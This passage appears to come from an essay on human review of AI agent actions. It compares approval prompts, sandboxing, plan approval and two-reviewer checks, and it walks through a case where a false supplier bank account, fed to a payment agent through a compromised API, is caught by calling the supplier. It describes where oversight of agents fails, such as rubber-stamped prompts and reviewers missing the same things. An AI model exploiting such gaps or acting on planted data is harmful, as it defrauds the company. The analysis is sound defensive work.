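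Opponents of routine approval consider it a formality that shifts blame to whoever approved the action. Anthropic argues in its usage study that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". But in its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026) also calls approval of individual actions an important backstop.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of review. The evidence against review comes mostly from people who approve long streams of commands with little information. It shows that a company can't assume its reviewers are attentive just because it has appointed some, but not that an employee would approve one $40,000 payment a week without scrutiny when given the relevant evidence.

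Most proposals start by cutting the number of approval requests. Letting commands run unprompted inside a sandbox reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A company could also reserve review for actions it can't undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls are irreversible. At that rate, 100,000 actions would produce 800 reviews, or about 27 hours' work at two minutes per review.

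Another way is to approve a whole plan once. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Plan Mode, in which the user can edit and approve all of Claude's intended steps before it begins. This can help catch mistakes of strategy, but it wouldn't catch the false account number, which reaches the agent only after someone has approved the plan to update supplier records and pay invoices.

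Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers, so prompt counts alone don't measure safety. A second group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, but approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the second group and that group's rules determined which prompts its members saw.

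For irreversible actions, a company can require two reviewers. If each misses 30% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 9%. Two reviews cost $8, so the average cost in dollars is 8 + 900p, where p is the probability that the action is harmful. This is less than the cost of blocking when p is below about 1.3%, so review is just worthwhile for the flagged messages with a 1.2% chance of being bad. However, two people who look at the same screen may overlook the same things, and the company then pays for two reviews but still misses 30% of harmful actions. It would do better to have one person inspect the order while the other looks for outside evidence.

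The company can measure how often its reviewers miss harmful actions by adding fake ones to the queue that the enforcement point will never carry out. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the true catch rate for actions of that kind is probably between 46% and 88%. The company should spread the tests over the whole shift, since reviewers' attention seems to fall as they see more prompts, and the tests should be no easier to spot than real attacks. It can then put the measured rate into the cost formula and stop using review where it costs more than it saves.

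### A call to the number on file

In the bank-account case, the employee can't tell whether the supplier really changed banks just by reading the screen carefully, because it would look the same either way. The employee has to ask the supplier through a separate channel.

On Wednesday, the enforcement point holds the new account number and the payment. An employee looks up the supplier's phone number in a record that is older than the change and that no agent can edit, because the attacker could have put a false number in the API response. The employee calls the supplier rather than waiting for a call, since anyone can call and claim to be the supplier. The employee then asks which account the supplier uses. Reading out the new account number for confirmation would be riskier, because a busy clerk might simply say yes.

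The clerk gives the old account number and says the supplier has not changed banks. The employee rejects the change, and on Friday the payment agent sends the $40,000 to the old account. The supplier now knows that someone has broken into its system, and the company ignores account changes from that API until the supplier repairs it. If the clerk had given the new number, the employee would have approved the change.

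A ten-minute call costs $20 at the same hourly rate as the $4 review. If calls expose nine false numbers in ten, a call before a $40,000 payment is cheaper than paying unchecked when the chance of a false number exceeds

20 / (0.9 × 40,000) ≈ 0.06%

The company can therefore make a phone call for every change without scoring any of them. With 500 suppliers who each change banks once every ten years, that means about 50 calls a year, or a little over eight hours' work.

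The call can still fail if the attacker has an accomplice at the supplier, also controls its phones, or changed the phone number on file months earlier. To prevent the last of these, the company should hold changes to phone numbers as it does changes to bank accounts, and confirm them through the old number. If nobody at the supplier answers before Friday, the company delays the payment.
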